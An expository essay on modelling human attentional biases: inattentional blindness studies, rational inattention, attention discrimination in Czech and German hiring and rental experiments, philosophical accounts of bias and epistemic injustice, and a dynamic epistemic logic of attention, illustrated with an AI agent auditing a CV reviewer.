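# How an AI agent can model human attentional biases

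## What attention does to belief, and the observer's problem

Selective attention means taking in or prioritising some of the available information while processing the rest less or not at all. This is mostly a strength, because nobody can take in everything at once, but it also limits what people come to believe. A person who never takes in a line of a document learns nothing from it, and a person who regularly passes over the same sort of line, or the same sort of speaker, ends up with a lopsided picture. An attentional bias is a regular pattern of this kind, not a single lapse, judged against a stated standard of what deserved attention.

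Logicians, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have written formal models of how attention shapes what people believe and do, some with artificial agents in mind. In *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models*, Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl (2025) work through examples in which an AI agent reasons about what a human reader overlooks. They hope such systems could detect attentional biases and perhaps correct them. However, an agent cannot observe attention directly and has to infer it from things that often, but not always, accompany it.

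### Attention and its near neighbours

Attending to something means selecting it in order to respond to it, whether by answering, reaching, memorising or reasoning. Gaze, awareness, memory and belief usually accompany attention, so an observer can easily confuse them with it.

Gaze is the direction of the eyes, and people can look at something without noticing it. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) opens with everyday failures of this kind, such as staring at a cluttered desk and missing the car keys on it. People can also attend to something they aren't looking at, as when a dinner guest looks at the host but listens to the next table. Vision scientists call attention "covert" when it is away from the point of gaze and "overt" when it moves the eyes to its target.

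Awareness is conscious experience, and attention may occur without it. Someone talking to a companion at a party may keep shifting their eyes and interest to the door without realizing it. *What makes us conscious of our own agency?*, a philosophical article, cites experiments by Norman and colleagues as evidence that people can visually attend to objects they are not conscious of. Whether awareness can also occur without attention remains in dispute.

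People can attend to something without remembering or believing it. Someone may read a phone number carefully, dial it and forget it a minute later, and a shopper may read every word of a health claim on a bottle and not believe it. People also hold many beliefs that they are not attending to, such as the belief that they locked the front door this morning. Attention affects which information people weigh, but they may still reject that information.

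### The gorilla experiment

The best-known demonstration of these effects is *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999). Each observer watched a 75-second video of two teams of three, one in white shirts and one in black, moving around and passing basketballs. The observer silently counted one team's passes or, in a harder version, kept separate counts of bounce passes and aerial passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an open umbrella, or a shorter woman in a full gorilla suit, walked through the players and stayed in view for five seconds. Observers then wrote down their counts and answered four questions, from whether they had noticed anything unusual to whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen.

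Of the 192 observers in the analysis, 46% failed to report the figure. Half of the videos showed semi-transparent players who had been filmed separately and superimposed, which made everything harder to see, but a third of observers missed the figure even in ordinary footage. Poor visibility does not explain these misses, because in earlier studies by Ulric Neisser, whose design Simons and Chabris revived, people who watched without a counting task always noticed the woman with the umbrella.

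Psychologists call this effect inattentional blindness, which means failing to report a visible but unexpected thing while attending to something else. There are two reasons to doubt that observers who didn't report the gorilla were blind to it. One is that they may have seen it and forgotten it at once. Simons and Chabris thought this unlikely because the replay surprised observers, and because people in an earlier experiment were no more likely to notice the umbrella woman when the video stopped as soon as she had left (33%) than when it played in full (35%). They conceded that experiments may never settle the question, because someone can always argue that observers forgot before they were asked.

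The other doubt is more recent and rests on far more data. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested about 25,000 people online. In their first experiment, people judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared off to one side. Some 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the experimenters told these people there had been a line and asked which side it was on, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is a group result and does not show that any particular person saw the line. The findings also have limits. Young (2024), in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, notes that non-noticers in the fifth experiment beat chance on the colour and type of a moving shape but showed no apparent awareness of where it was or which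 way it went.

It seems safest, then, to treat inattention as a matter of degree. This matters less for a model of belief than for a theory of consciousness, because a person who instantly forgot the gorilla or kept a faint trace of it still left the room without believing there had been one.

### What people conclude, and what they expect to notice

People can take their own failure to notice something as a sign that it did not happen. None of the 88 observers who missed the figure recalled it when asked directly, and several did not believe it had been there until they watched the tape again. Belardinelli and Bolander (2023), in *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*, cite the experiment for a stronger claim, that people often believe that what they did not notice did not happen. The 1999 paper gives no count beyond "several", so it is unclear how often this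 occurs. Someone who overlooks a fact may keep their earlier opinion, or lack of one, or may come to believe that the fact is false. A model has to allow for both, as the formal version of the gorilla case does.

People also overestimate how much they would notice. When Levin and Angelone described the gorilla study to participants in 2008, 88% thought they would have seen the gorilla. *A survey of what legal populations believe and know about inattentional blindness* (Cullen, Paterson and colleagues, 2024) compares this with the 42% who did see it. That 42% comes from a single condition with twelve people, but the rate across all the gorilla videos was 44%, so the gap doesn't depend on that small sample. In *What People Believe about How Memory Works* (Simons and Chabris, 2011), a representative telephone survey of the United States, 77.5% of respondents agreed that people generally notice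 unexpected things while paying attention to something else, but 13 of 16 memory experts disagreed. Respondents with more education did better on the survey's other five memory questions but not on this one.

Knowing about the effect doesn't prevent it either. In Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Simons describes a 2010 sequel he made for viewers who expected the gorilla. They watched for it so closely that they missed other unexpected events.

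People make the same mistake about others. Cullen and colleagues report a study in which mock jurors read about a man who claimed not to have seen a fight, and 53% believed he had seen it. A machine that assumes people notice everything they can see would make this mistake too. Belardinelli and Bolander give the example of a robot in a rescue team that wrongly assumes a human colleague has spotted a danger.

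### From attention to behaviour, and back

A forward model predicts a person's beliefs or behaviour from what they attend to. Its inputs are the available information, the part the person took in, and what the person already believed and wanted. For someone counting the white team's passes, a simple forward model would predict a roughly correct count, no mention of a gorilla, and surprise at the replay.

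Inverse inference works back from observed behaviour or reports to the attention that produced them. It depends on the forward model and on having behaviour that attention detectably affected. In the gorilla experiment, the correlation between noticing the figure and miscounting the passes averaged only 0.15 across fifteen conditions, so an observer who had only the pass counts could hardly have told who had missed the figure.

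Belardinelli and colleagues give an example closer to working life. Ann is about to review the CV of an applicant for a post in her lab. The CV lists several papers in top-tier journals and significant contributions to diversity. Ann believes that she will pay attention to everything, but she concentrates on the research record and passes over the diversity work. Her lab uses an AI agent to check whether reviewers pay more attention to some parts of CVs than to others. The agent has read the whole CV. It has no information about which parts Ann prioritises, but it correctly assumes that she overestimates her own attention.

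Suppose the agent sees only what Ann writes and decides. She praises the publications, does not mention diversity and ranks the applicant third. The observer's problem is to use the CV, the note and the ranking to infer what Ann took in.

Her silence is some evidence, and a small calculation with invented figures shows how much. Say the agent starts at even odds that Ann overlooked the diversity section. Its forward model is that reviewers who take in such a section mention it 60% of the time, and that reviewers who overlook it never do. After a silent note, the probability that she overlooked it is

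(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.71.

If attentive reviewers mention such things only 10% of the time, the 0.4 becomes 0.9 and the answer falls to about 0.53, barely above the agent's starting estimate. The note is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how often attentive reviewers mention such things. A reviewer who read the section and thought it unimportant would also have kept silent.

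A false statement would give the agent stronger evidence that Ann missed the CV's section on diversity work. If she noticed no such work and assumes there was none, she may write that the applicant has done nothing in this area. A careful reader who had taken in the section would be unlikely to write that.

### Three kinds of evidence

An agent in this position may have reports, choices and actions, or gaze and timing to go on.

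Ann's reports are what she writes, or says when asked. They can be very specific, but she can only report what she knows about her own attention. If asked whether she read the whole CV, she will sincerely say yes even if she didn't. Questions about single items get more accurate answers, though people lean toward saying no. In their fifth experiment, Nartker and colleagues found that 71% of people said they had noticed something when an extra shape had appeared, and about 7% said so when none had. Signal detection theory, the standard method for separating what people can detect from how readily they say yes, defines this bias as c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is the rate of correct yes answers, F is the rate of false ones, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Zero means no bias, and the value here is 0.45, which means people preferred to answer "no" and had noticed more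 than they reported.

The wording of the question matters as well. Simons and Chabris describe a study in which a woman carrying a basketball asked passers-by for directions and a passing crowd secretly took the ball from her. Only a minority said anything about her had changed. Once the experimenter asked about a basketball, most of the others remembered it and could describe its unusual colouring. An agent that stopped at the first question would have wrongly concluded that these people hadn't noticed the ball, when they just hadn't recalled it without a prompt.

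Ann's choices and actions include how she ranks the candidates, whom she invites and which documents she asks for. If she asks for a list of outreach projects that is already on page three, that suggests she missed the page. Unlike her reports, her actions don't depend on how well she knows herself, but they reflect her preferences as well as her attention. The applicant may be ranked third because Ann missed something or because she cares most about publications.

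Gaze and timing data, such as where a reader's eyes rest and how long a page stays open, are the evidence closest to the moment of reading. Even these don't show what the reader noticed, because people can look at something and still miss it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of clinical studies, therefore requires noticing to be measured directly, through an explicit report or an action.

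### A limited resource or a process of selection

Psychologists disagree about why people take in only part of what is there. The older view is that attention is a limited resource, or at least draws on one. *Capacity Limits Lead to Information Bottlenecks in Ongoing Rapid Motor Behaviors* describes a central pool of resources, commonly called attention, that the brain divides among tasks. This idea goes back to Daniel Kahneman. On this view, inattentional blindness occurs because a demanding task uses up most of the pool and leaves little for noticing something unexpected, such as a person in a gorilla suit. *Visual attention*, a review, gives a neural version in which objects compete for brain mechanisms of limited capacity. A single neuron in a visual area cannot give a clear signal about several objects at once.

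The opposing view is that attention is selection and does not require a limited resource. In the opening talk of *Computational theories of attention in decision making* (2026), a July conference session, the speaker argued that the usual evidence for limited capacity, a drop in performance as load rises, also appears in models with unlimited capacity. The speaker proposed that attention is a process of choice in which people amplify the information they need for their goals. A second talk questioned whether attention needs its own mechanism. A neural network without such a mechanism, trained on the same inputs and rewards as monkeys in a laboratory task, learned to emphasise the task-relevant feature much as the monkeys' brains did.

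Rosenholtz takes a third position in *Visual Attention in Crisis*. She banned the word "attention" in her lab for a year and concluded that many effects attributed to attention arise from the loss of detail in peripheral vision. She still argues that people have a limit, but she thinks it applies to the complexity of the tasks they can perform.

The gorilla data don't settle the question. As a resource theorist would expect, fewer people noticed the gorilla when the counting task was hard (45%) than when it was easy (64%). But 58% of those who counted the black team's passes noticed the gorilla, which was also black, compared with 27% of those who counted the white team's. Both groups had the same kind of counting task, so this difference looks more like an effect of what people were selecting.

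To work out what Ann believes, the agent needs to know which parts of the CV she took in, but not whether she missed the rest because her capacity was limited or because she wasn't looking for it. The logics don't settle that question either. Belardinelli and colleagues' logic needs no fixed budget of attention, while Belardinelli and Rendsvig (2021), in *Epistemic Planning with Attention as a Bounded Resource*, build one into a logic of the same family. The distinction matters when the agent wants to predict what an intervention would do. If it prompts Ann to read the diversity section, a fixed budget implies that she will read something else less closely, while a pure selection account does not.

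## When ignoring something, or someone, is a bias

If Ann misses the diversity section of one CV, her lab's AI agent learns very little about her, because the lapse may have been caused by something like a ringing phone. If she passes over the same section in CV after CV, she has a tendency, meaning a stable pattern in what she takes in. To call that tendency a bias, the agent also needs a standard for how much attention the section deserved.

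An agent can distinguish a tendency from random lapses after fairly few repetitions. Suppose reviewers skip any given section of a CV one time in five at random. A reviewer with no habit of skipping the diversity section would then skip it in five CVs in a row with a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. The agent should still compare that section with the others, because a reviewer who skips half of all sections on Friday afternoons is probably just tired. It should also allow for the number of comparisons it makes, since a few such runs will occur by chance among thousands of reviewers and sections.

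Repeatedly ignoring something is not in itself a bias, though. Ann has ignored the page numbers on every CV she has read, and nobody has reason to object.

### What turns a tendency into a bias

Philosophers disagree about whether bias is bad by definition. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) imagines three evaluators who reject Mary for graduate study in mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking. Ms. O sincerely holds egalitarian views, but Mary just seems less suitable to her. MatGPT is a program trained on records of which past students did well. The three share no belief, yet they all go from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable.

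Johnson and Louise Antony defend a functional account, on which that step makes all three biased. They argue that evidence never settles by itself which conclusion is right, which philosophers call underdetermination. Any reasoner with limited evidence therefore needs assumptions that favour some conclusions over others. On this account, biases are those assumptions, and many of them are useful. For example, people see a flat, shaded circle as a bump because the human visual system assumes that light comes from above. Calling something a bias therefore implies no blame, and separating good biases from bad ones requires a further theory.

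Thomas Kelly defends the opposing view, that a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. The norm may be moral, practical, or about how people ought to form beliefs. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* argues, against Johnson, that many paradigm cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination. A possible example from attention is a reviewer who never opens certain files. She has failed to collect evidence, rather than drawn a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence she has. Johnson could reply that the reviewer relied on an assumption about what was in the files. That reply works for a reviewer who expects the files to be poor, but less well for one who never thinks about them.

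An attentional bias is a bias in Kelly's sense when judged against a stated standard. Johnson's warning that people often can't detect their own biases by introspection is still useful for an agent. An agent that looked only for openly held beliefs would detect Mr. T's bias but miss Ms. O's.

Kelly's definition doesn't specify which standard to use. For attention, three obvious candidates are whether a person made the best use of limited attention, whether she reached accurate conclusions, and whether she gave other people the hearing they were owed. A reviewer can meet one of these standards and fail another.

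### The best use of limited attention

Reading takes time, and a reviewer with eighty CVs can't read all of them closely. The economist Christopher Sims developed the best-known account of how a sensible person would cope, which economists call rational inattention. The person chooses what to take in so as to maximise

expected payoff − λ × information taken in,

where λ is the cost of one unit of information. It is rational to ignore something whenever taking it in would cost more than it is likely to be worth.

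Suppose there is a 5% chance that reading the diversity section would change Ann's decision, and that a change would be worth 20 units to her. The expected benefit of reading it is 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit. If she values the time and effort of reading it at 2 units, she does better to skip it, and with the same numbers she would skip it on every CV. Reading it would be worthwhile if the chance of a change were above 10% or the change were worth more than 40 units.

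This example treats reading as all or nothing, but Sims's approach also covers how closely to read. It measures information as a reduction in uncertainty. If Ann's uncertainty about an applicant's quality follows a normal curve, the information she gains, in bits, is

½ log₂ (variance before reading / variance after reading).

A reading that halves the standard deviation cuts the variance to a quarter, so it uses one bit. Halving the standard deviation again uses a second bit but removes less uncertainty. Ann should stop when the next bit is no longer worth the attention it takes. *Attention Discrimination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2014) applies this kind of reasoning to hiring and renting, and its model allows for either sort of cost.

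Rational inattention has some weaknesses as a standard for bias. The calculation relies on Ann's own guess about something she hasn't read. If the true chance of a change is 15%, reading the section would bring 3 units and use 2, so she loses 1 unit on every CV by skipping it. She is also unlikely to find out, because the evidence against her guess is in the sections she skips. She meets the standard if it is applied with her estimate but fails it if it is applied with the true chance, so an agent has to be clear about which version it is using. She could check her guess with little effort by reading a few sections at random.

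The theory also takes a person's goals as given. If Ann doesn't care about diversity work at all, she gains nothing by changing her decision because of it, so skipping the section is always rational under the theory, whatever her lab wants from its reviewers. And an observer who is free to choose λ can make almost any neglect look rational by assuming that reading took enough effort.

### Where the standards disagree

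A radiologist who checks X-rays for broken ribs ignores the make of the machine. Her tendency is strong and stable, but it is not a bias by any of the three standards, because the make has no bearing on what she needs to find out. Ignoring a shadow on the lung can be good specialisation or a bias, depending on her job. It may be the best use of her attention if the question is about ribs and the queue is long, but it is a poor use if the aim is the patient's health.

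Now suppose Ann reads the diversity section carefully and decides that it should not affect her ranking. She may be wrong or unfair, but she has no attentional bias, because she took the information in. If the agent saw only her note and ranking, it could not tell whether she had dismissed the section or skipped it.

The hardest case is a reviewer who skips a whole group's files because she expects them not to matter. Say 100 applicants come from a little-known university, and she correctly expects that reading their files would change her shortlist in five cases. With the figures used above, reading all 100 would take 200 units and return 100, so skipping them is the better use of her time. But skipping them is worse for accuracy, because she misses five people who belonged on the shortlist, and all five errors fall on graduates of one university. It is worse still for fairness, because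 all 100 applied on the understanding that somebody would read what they sent.

An agent can report that the reviewer opened none of the 100 files from this university and that the lab's policy is to read every file. Someone who thinks the policy is wasteful can then dispute it and still accept the count. This is more useful than reporting only that the reviewer is biased, which would hide the disagreement about the policy.

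### Prejudice as a pattern of attention

Belardinelli and colleagues want their logic to cover neglect of people as well as topics. In one example, a reader pays attention to what one candidate says about a research topic but not to what another says about it. They draw on two philosophical arguments that such neglect can amount to prejudice or injustice.

Some of the information a person holds is easier to access than the rest, and Munton (2021) calls the resulting pattern a salience structure. In *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*, she argues that a person is prejudiced against a group when their salience structure is unduly organised around that category. On this account, prejudice doesn't require a hostile belief or feeling, it need not show in behaviour, and the information involved may all be accurate and well founded.

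Suppose Ann knows ten true things about an applicant, including that the applicant won a thesis prize and has young children. If the children come to mind whenever Ann thinks of her, and the prize hardly ever does, then on Munton's account Ann could count as prejudiced against mothers, even though everything she believes is true. This kind of bias affects how readily a person recalls what they already know, so even a reviewer who reads every line of an application can have it.

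Munton defines "unduly" in epistemic terms, so the fault lies in how the person organises information and not only in the harm that follows. But good organisation seems to depend on what a person is trying to do. Somebody arranging childcare for a conference, for example, ought to think of the applicant's children first. Also, if prejudice need not show in behaviour, an agent that can observe only behaviour may miss some of it.

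Smith and Archer (2020), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Attention Economy*, are concerned with attention to people as sources of knowledge and as people who can learn. They call it an epistemic attention deficit when someone gets less of this attention than they are due. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. What a person says can't influence anyone's beliefs unless somebody pays attention to it, however credible they would have found it.
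2. Attention also shapes which topics people think are worth discussing and what they take for granted when they discuss them.
3. People who get too little attention therefore have less influence over other people's beliefs and over this shared background.
4. Contributing to shared knowledge is an essential part of being someone who knows things, and being treated as such a person matters morally.
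5. So giving people less of this attention than they are due harms them and does them an injustice.

Smith and Archer distinguish this from testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve. A listener can't doubt a speaker she hasn't noticed. In *It is not enough to listen carefully*, Smith and Archer quote a classroom scene recorded by the sociologist Jessica Calarco. A pupil, Shawn, raises his hand and quietly says his teacher's name. The teacher, busy with questions from a group of middle-class pupils, doesn't hear him or see his hand, and Shawn puts it down. The teacher doesn't know Shawn had a question, so he hasn't judged it to be a bad one.

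The kind of attention matters too. A teacher may spend most of a lesson controlling a disruptive pupil and still neglect him by giving no attention to what he thinks.

The weakest point in the argument is the word "due". Smith and Archer define a deficit as less attention than someone is due, so every deficit is unjust by definition and the dispute becomes how much each person is owed. They acknowledge that they have no full theory of this, but they do distinguish an absolute shortfall from a relative one. For example, a long report on poverty might quote enough poor people to meet any reasonable minimum and still give far more space to the wealthy.

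Smith and Archer also discuss a case in which fairness and accuracy conflict. A teacher wants to know who let the class hamster out. She asks one pupil she knows to be truthful, ignores the other witnesses who are keen to speak, and does the same whenever something similar happens. She gets the right answer, so if the only aim of inquiry is to reach the truth, she may have done nothing wrong. Smith and Archer accept that she may still have wronged the other pupils. They add that she could be losing good sources in the long run by never trying them.

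Another objection is that unequal attention may not come from anything in the mind of the person giving it. Calarco found that working-class children asked teachers for help less often than middle-class children, partly because their parents had taught them to defer to teachers. A teacher who helps whoever asks, regardless of class, will then give middle-class pupils more attention. Smith and Archer still count this as a deficit, because they think social structures can cause one without any individual being to blame. An agent should not treat unequal attention to two groups as evidence, by itself, that the teacher is biased. It would need data on how she responds when pupils from each group ask equally often.

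People who try to correct such patterns may not succeed. Smith and Archer describe the journalist Adrienne LaFrance, who went through a year of her own reporting in 2013 and found that only 25% of the people she had quoted or mentioned were women. She repeated the exercise two years later and got the same result. A machine could easily do this kind of audit, but it would cover only the people a reporter mentioned, and she may have listened to others.

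Smith and Archer extend the ethics of belief to attention, and so does *Rumination and Wronging*. The paper argues that philosophers who study how people wrong each other through their beliefs have neglected what people attend to.

### Why a rational reader might neglect a group

Bartoš and colleagues use the term "attention discrimination" for differences in how much information people gather about members of different groups. In an earlier American experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, better résumés raised callbacks more for applicants with white-sounding names than for those with African-American-sounding names. Attention discrimination could explain this if some employers stopped reading when they saw an African-American-sounding name, but callbacks alone can't show whether any did.

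In the model that Bartoš and colleagues propose, a decision-maker sees an applicant's name and infers the applicant's group. She has a belief about the average quality of that group. She then chooses how closely to read the application, and her final estimate is

ξ × what the application indicates + (1 − ξ) × the group average,

where ξ, her level of attention, runs from 0 for no reading to nearly 1 for very careful reading. She accepts the applicant if the estimate is above some bar. The less she reads, the more the group average decides the outcome.

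Reading is useful only if it might change her mind, and it is most likely to do so when the group average is close to the bar. A small example with invented figures shows the consequences. Suppose quality within each group varies with a standard deviation of 1, and that the decision-maker believes the majority averages 0 and the minority −0.5. If she can learn an applicant's exact quality by reading, the value of doing so is

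φ(d) − d × [1 − Φ(d)],

where d is the distance between the group average and the bar, φ is the height of the normal curve at d, and Φ is the area to its left. This comes to 0.083 when d is 1 and 0.029 when d is 1.5. Let reading cost 0.05.

An employer who wants only the best applicants sets the bar at 1. The majority average is 1 below the bar and the minority average is 1.5 below it, so she reads majority applications and rejects minority applications without reading them. About 16% of majority applicants get through, but no minority applicants do, even though about 7% of them meet the bar.

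A landlord who would take almost anyone sets the bar at −1.5. The majority average is now 1.5 above the bar, and the minority average is only 1 above it. He accepts majority applicants without reading about them, including the 7% or so who fall short, but he reads about minority applicants and rejects 16% of them. Only the bar has changed from the earlier case, while his beliefs and the effort of reading are the same. The minority does worse in both cases because its applicants got too little attention when it could have helped them, and now get more when it can only hurt them.

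Bartoš and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call selective markets such as hiring "cherry-picking" and lenient ones such as renting "lemon-dropping". The result has exceptions. If the bar for acceptance lies between the two group averages and closer to the disadvantaged group's, that group gets more attention and benefits from it. An outstanding applicant from that group may also gain from a suspicious landlord's extra reading. If reading takes no effort, or so much that nobody does it, both groups get equal attention.

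The decision-maker in this model makes the best use of her attention, so by that standard she has no bias. But "quality" in the model means whatever she values, which Bartoš and colleagues say can include her own taste for an applicant's ethnicity, or the tastes of her customers or neighbours. So an employer who simply dislikes a minority would also count as optimising. The model explains how someone with given beliefs and tastes would distribute attention, but it doesn't justify those beliefs or tastes.

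### What landlords and employers opened

To test the model, Bartoš and colleagues sent applications from invented people and recorded who looked at them. In the first experiment, between December 2009 and August 2010, they answered 1,800 rental advertisements in the Czech Republic, mostly in Prague. The applicant had one of three names: Jiří Hájek, a typical majority name; Phan Quyet Nguyen, which most people recognised as Vietnamese; or Gejza Horváth, which 82% of people in a small survey took to be Roma. Some emails gave only the name, while others also linked to the applicant's personal website. Each link carried a hidden number that identified the landlord. The website kept five facts, such as education and occupation, in closed boxes. Visitors could open only one box at a time with the mouse, so the software could log which facts each landlord looked at.

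The second experiment, in 2012, used the same names to apply for 274 Czech jobs in sales, customer service and administration. The link led to a résumé with "learn more" buttons. The third, in 2013, sent applications with German or Turkish names to 745 employers in Germany. This time the link produced a server error message, and the researchers measured persistence by counting how often each employer tried to open the résumé and recording whether the employer wrote back to ask for it again.

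| Market | Name on the application | Opened the link | Invited the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech rentals | Majority | 33% | 72% |
| Czech rentals | Asian | 38% | 49% |
| Czech rentals | Roma | 44% | 49% |
| Czech jobs | Majority | 63% | 14% |
| Czech jobs | Asian | 47% | 5% |
| Czech jobs | Roma | 66% | 8% |
| German jobs | Majority | 81% | not measured |
| German jobs | Turkish | 75% | not measured |

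These figures come from the working paper. In the published version, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2016) report the same overall pattern, in which minority names reduced employers' efforts to inspect résumés but increased landlords' efforts to find out about tenants.

Landlords read more about minority applicants and invited fewer of them. An agent that treated low attention as the sign of discrimination would have concluded that these landlords favoured minorities. Other results suggest that curiosity about unfamiliar people doesn't explain the extra reading. The detail landlords were clearly more likely to look up for minority applicants was occupation, which bears on whether an applicant can pay the rent. What landlords learned also affected their decisions. They were 15 percentage points more likely to invite a minority applicant when the email described the applicant as a single non-smoker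 with a steady job and a college degree than when it gave only the name. The same description made no difference to the majority applicant, whom 78% of landlords invited either way.

In Germany the gap was wider for actions that took more effort. Employers were only slightly more likely to click on the link for a majority applicant, but 31% wrote to ask for his résumé again, compared with 19% for an applicant with a Turkish name. The researchers also had some applicants mention that they had been looking for work for a year and a half, which lowered the share of employers who opened the résumé from 83% to 73%. The model predicts this, because any bad sign seen early should lower the expected value of reading on.

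The evidence for the reversal between markets is weaker than the summary suggests, because neither minority shows a clear reversal on its own. Landlords paid extra attention to applicants with Roma names, and that increase is statistically clear, but employers opened Roma applicants' résumés about as often as the majority's. For Asian names, the drop in attention among employers is clear, while the increase among landlords could be due to chance. Bartoš and colleagues acknowledge that the Roma result in the job market doesn't fit their prediction that Roma applicants would get less attention than the majority and more than Asian applicants.

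Renting and hiring also differ in ways other than selectivity. Landlords may worry about damage and unpaid rent, while employers look for skills, and the two may differ in how informative they expect a minority applicant's details to be. Bartoš and colleagues think selectivity is the simplest explanation but advise caution. They could not vary selectivity within a single market, because few employers of any kind invite close to half of their applicants.

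The logs also don't show what anyone was thinking. A click shows only that someone opened a page. At some firms, an assistant prints every application for someone else to read, so we can't learn anything about the person who decides from a click there. Bartoš and colleagues also accept that employers may have acted out of automatic habit, without weighing the pros and cons. But they think the larger gap in Germany for actions that take more effort suggests deliberate choice, since writing an email is hardly automatic.

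Favourable information can help an applicant, but not if it is behind a link the employer never opens. Kaas and Manger (2011), in *Ethnic Discrimination in Germany's Labour Market*, answered 528 advertisements for student internships and found that a German name raised the chance of a callback by about 14% compared with a Turkish one. The difference disappeared among applications that included favourable reference letters.

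This is why it matters when a reviewer learns an applicant's group in Bartoš and colleagues' model. If she learns it only after deciding how closely to read, the group average can still sway her final judgement but cannot reduce her attention. The model predicts that this delay helps, or at least does not harm, the disadvantaged group in markets that are clearly selective or clearly lenient. An agent in Ann's lab could create the same delay by hiding names until she has finished reading, though Bartoš and colleagues did not test this in their experiments.

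## A logic in which people learn only what they attend to

To work out what Ann missed, her lab's AI agent needs a forward model precise enough to compute with. Dynamic epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies how events change what people know and believe, provides one. Given what each person attended to, it specifies exactly, without probabilities, what each of them believes afterwards, including what they believe about each other.

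### Beliefs as possible worlds

A logician describes Ann's beliefs by listing the ways things could be, as far as she can tell. Each of these is called a possible world, and in it every statement under discussion is either true or false. Suppose Ann is about to watch the gorilla video. Let p stand for "the players pass the ball 15 times" and g for "a gorilla crosses the scene". There are then four possible worlds: both statements are true, only p is true, only g is true, or neither is true.

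Arrows run from each world to the worlds a person considers possible there. Ann believes a statement if it is true in every world her arrows lead to, and "Ann believes p" is written B_a p. Before the video her arrows lead to all four worlds, so she believes neither p nor its opposite, ¬p. If they led only to the two worlds where p is true, she would believe p and still be unsure about g.

The same diagram also shows beliefs about beliefs. The reader finds what Bob thinks Ann believes by following Bob's arrows and then Ann's. A person's arrows don't have to lead back to the actual world, so she can have false beliefs.

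Logicians call this a Kripke model, after Saul Kripke, and write it M = (W, R, V). W is the set of worlds, R gives each person's arrows, and V lists the facts that are true in each world.

### Events that people see differently

An event model uses the same kind of diagram for things that happen. It has a set of events, a precondition for each event (a statement that must be true for the event to occur), and arrows from each event to the events a person thinks may have occurred instead.

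Suppose Ann and Bob don't know whether their train is cancelled, and in fact it is. The departure board changes to show the cancellation. Bob reads the board, but Ann is looking at her phone and doesn't realise anything has changed. The model has two events: "shown", whose precondition is that the train is cancelled, and "nothing", whose precondition is always true, written ⊤. When "shown" occurs, Bob's arrow leads back to "shown" and Ann's leads to "nothing". When "nothing" occurs, both arrows lead to "nothing".

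An operation called the product update combines the two diagrams to give everyone's new beliefs:

1. Pair each world with each event whose precondition is true in it. These pairs are the new worlds.
2. Draw a person's arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) if she had an arrow from world w to world v and also has one from event e to event f.
3. Keep the facts of each original world as they were.

Here the original worlds are "cancelled" and "running", and three pairs remain: (cancelled, shown), (cancelled, nothing) and (running, nothing). The pair (running, shown) is excluded because the board cannot truthfully show a cancellation if the train is running. The actual situation is (cancelled, shown). Bob's only arrow from there leads back to it, so he believes the train is cancelled. Ann's arrows from there lead to the two "nothing" pairs, so she is still unsure whether the train is running. Bob is also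 unsure in both pairs, so she wrongly believes that he doesn't know.

### From all-or-nothing attention to single facts

In the train example, the modeller decided by hand that Ann's arrow led to "nothing". A forward model of attention should derive that arrow from what she was attending to. Thomas Bolander and five co-authors built the first model of this kind in *Announcements to Attentive Agents* (2016). In their model, each person attends to either everything or nothing. People who are attending come to believe whatever someone announces, and the others believe that nothing happened.

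Such a model needs a separate event for every combination of attentive and inattentive people, for both true and false announcements, plus the event "nothing". That makes 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 events for n people, or 9 events for two people and 2,049 for ten.

All-or-nothing attention can't describe someone who counts the passes and misses the gorilla, because Ann would have to learn both facts or neither. It also assumes that people always know whether they are attending. Belardinelli and Bolander removed both restrictions. They gave each person a separate attention statement for each fact. A_a p means that Ann is attending to whether p is true, and she can attend to p without attending to g. (They wrote it h_a p, with h for "hearing", but the 2025 logic uses A_a p.)

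They also assumed that what people are exposed to is true. They use "revelation" to mean a truthful event that makes one or more facts available to everyone present, such as a video that shows both 15 passes and a gorilla. Two rules determine each person's arrows. Suppose e is the event that occurred and f is an event that Ann considers possible.

- **Attentiveness:** if e contains A_a p, then f contains A_a p and the revealed truth about p.
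- **Inertia:** if e does not contain A_a p, then f contains nothing about p.

Attentiveness means that Ann learns the facts she attends to and learns that she was attending to them. Inertia means that she keeps her earlier opinion, or lack of one, about everything else.

### The gorilla case, step by step

Belardinelli and Bolander apply these rules to Ann and Bob watching the video together. Bob has seen it before, so he already knows about the 15 passes and the gorilla, and he is attending to both. Ann is attending only to the passes, but she thinks she will notice everything. In the actual world, A_a p is true and A_a g is false, but A_a g is true in all four worlds that Ann considers possible, so B_a A_a g is true.

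The video then reveals p and g. Ann is attending to p, so by Attentiveness every event she considers possible includes the 15 passes. She is not attending to g, so by Inertia none of those events includes anything about a gorilla. The product update removes the two worlds where p is false and keeps one world with a gorilla and one without, so Ann now believes p but believes neither g nor ¬g.

Two of her other beliefs are false. She thinks Bob is also unsure about the gorilla, because in the event she believes took place, nobody saw whether there was one. She also still believes she was attending to whether there was a gorilla, because the update doesn't correct this. These beliefs are consistent with her uncertainty only if she thinks the video gave no information about gorillas.

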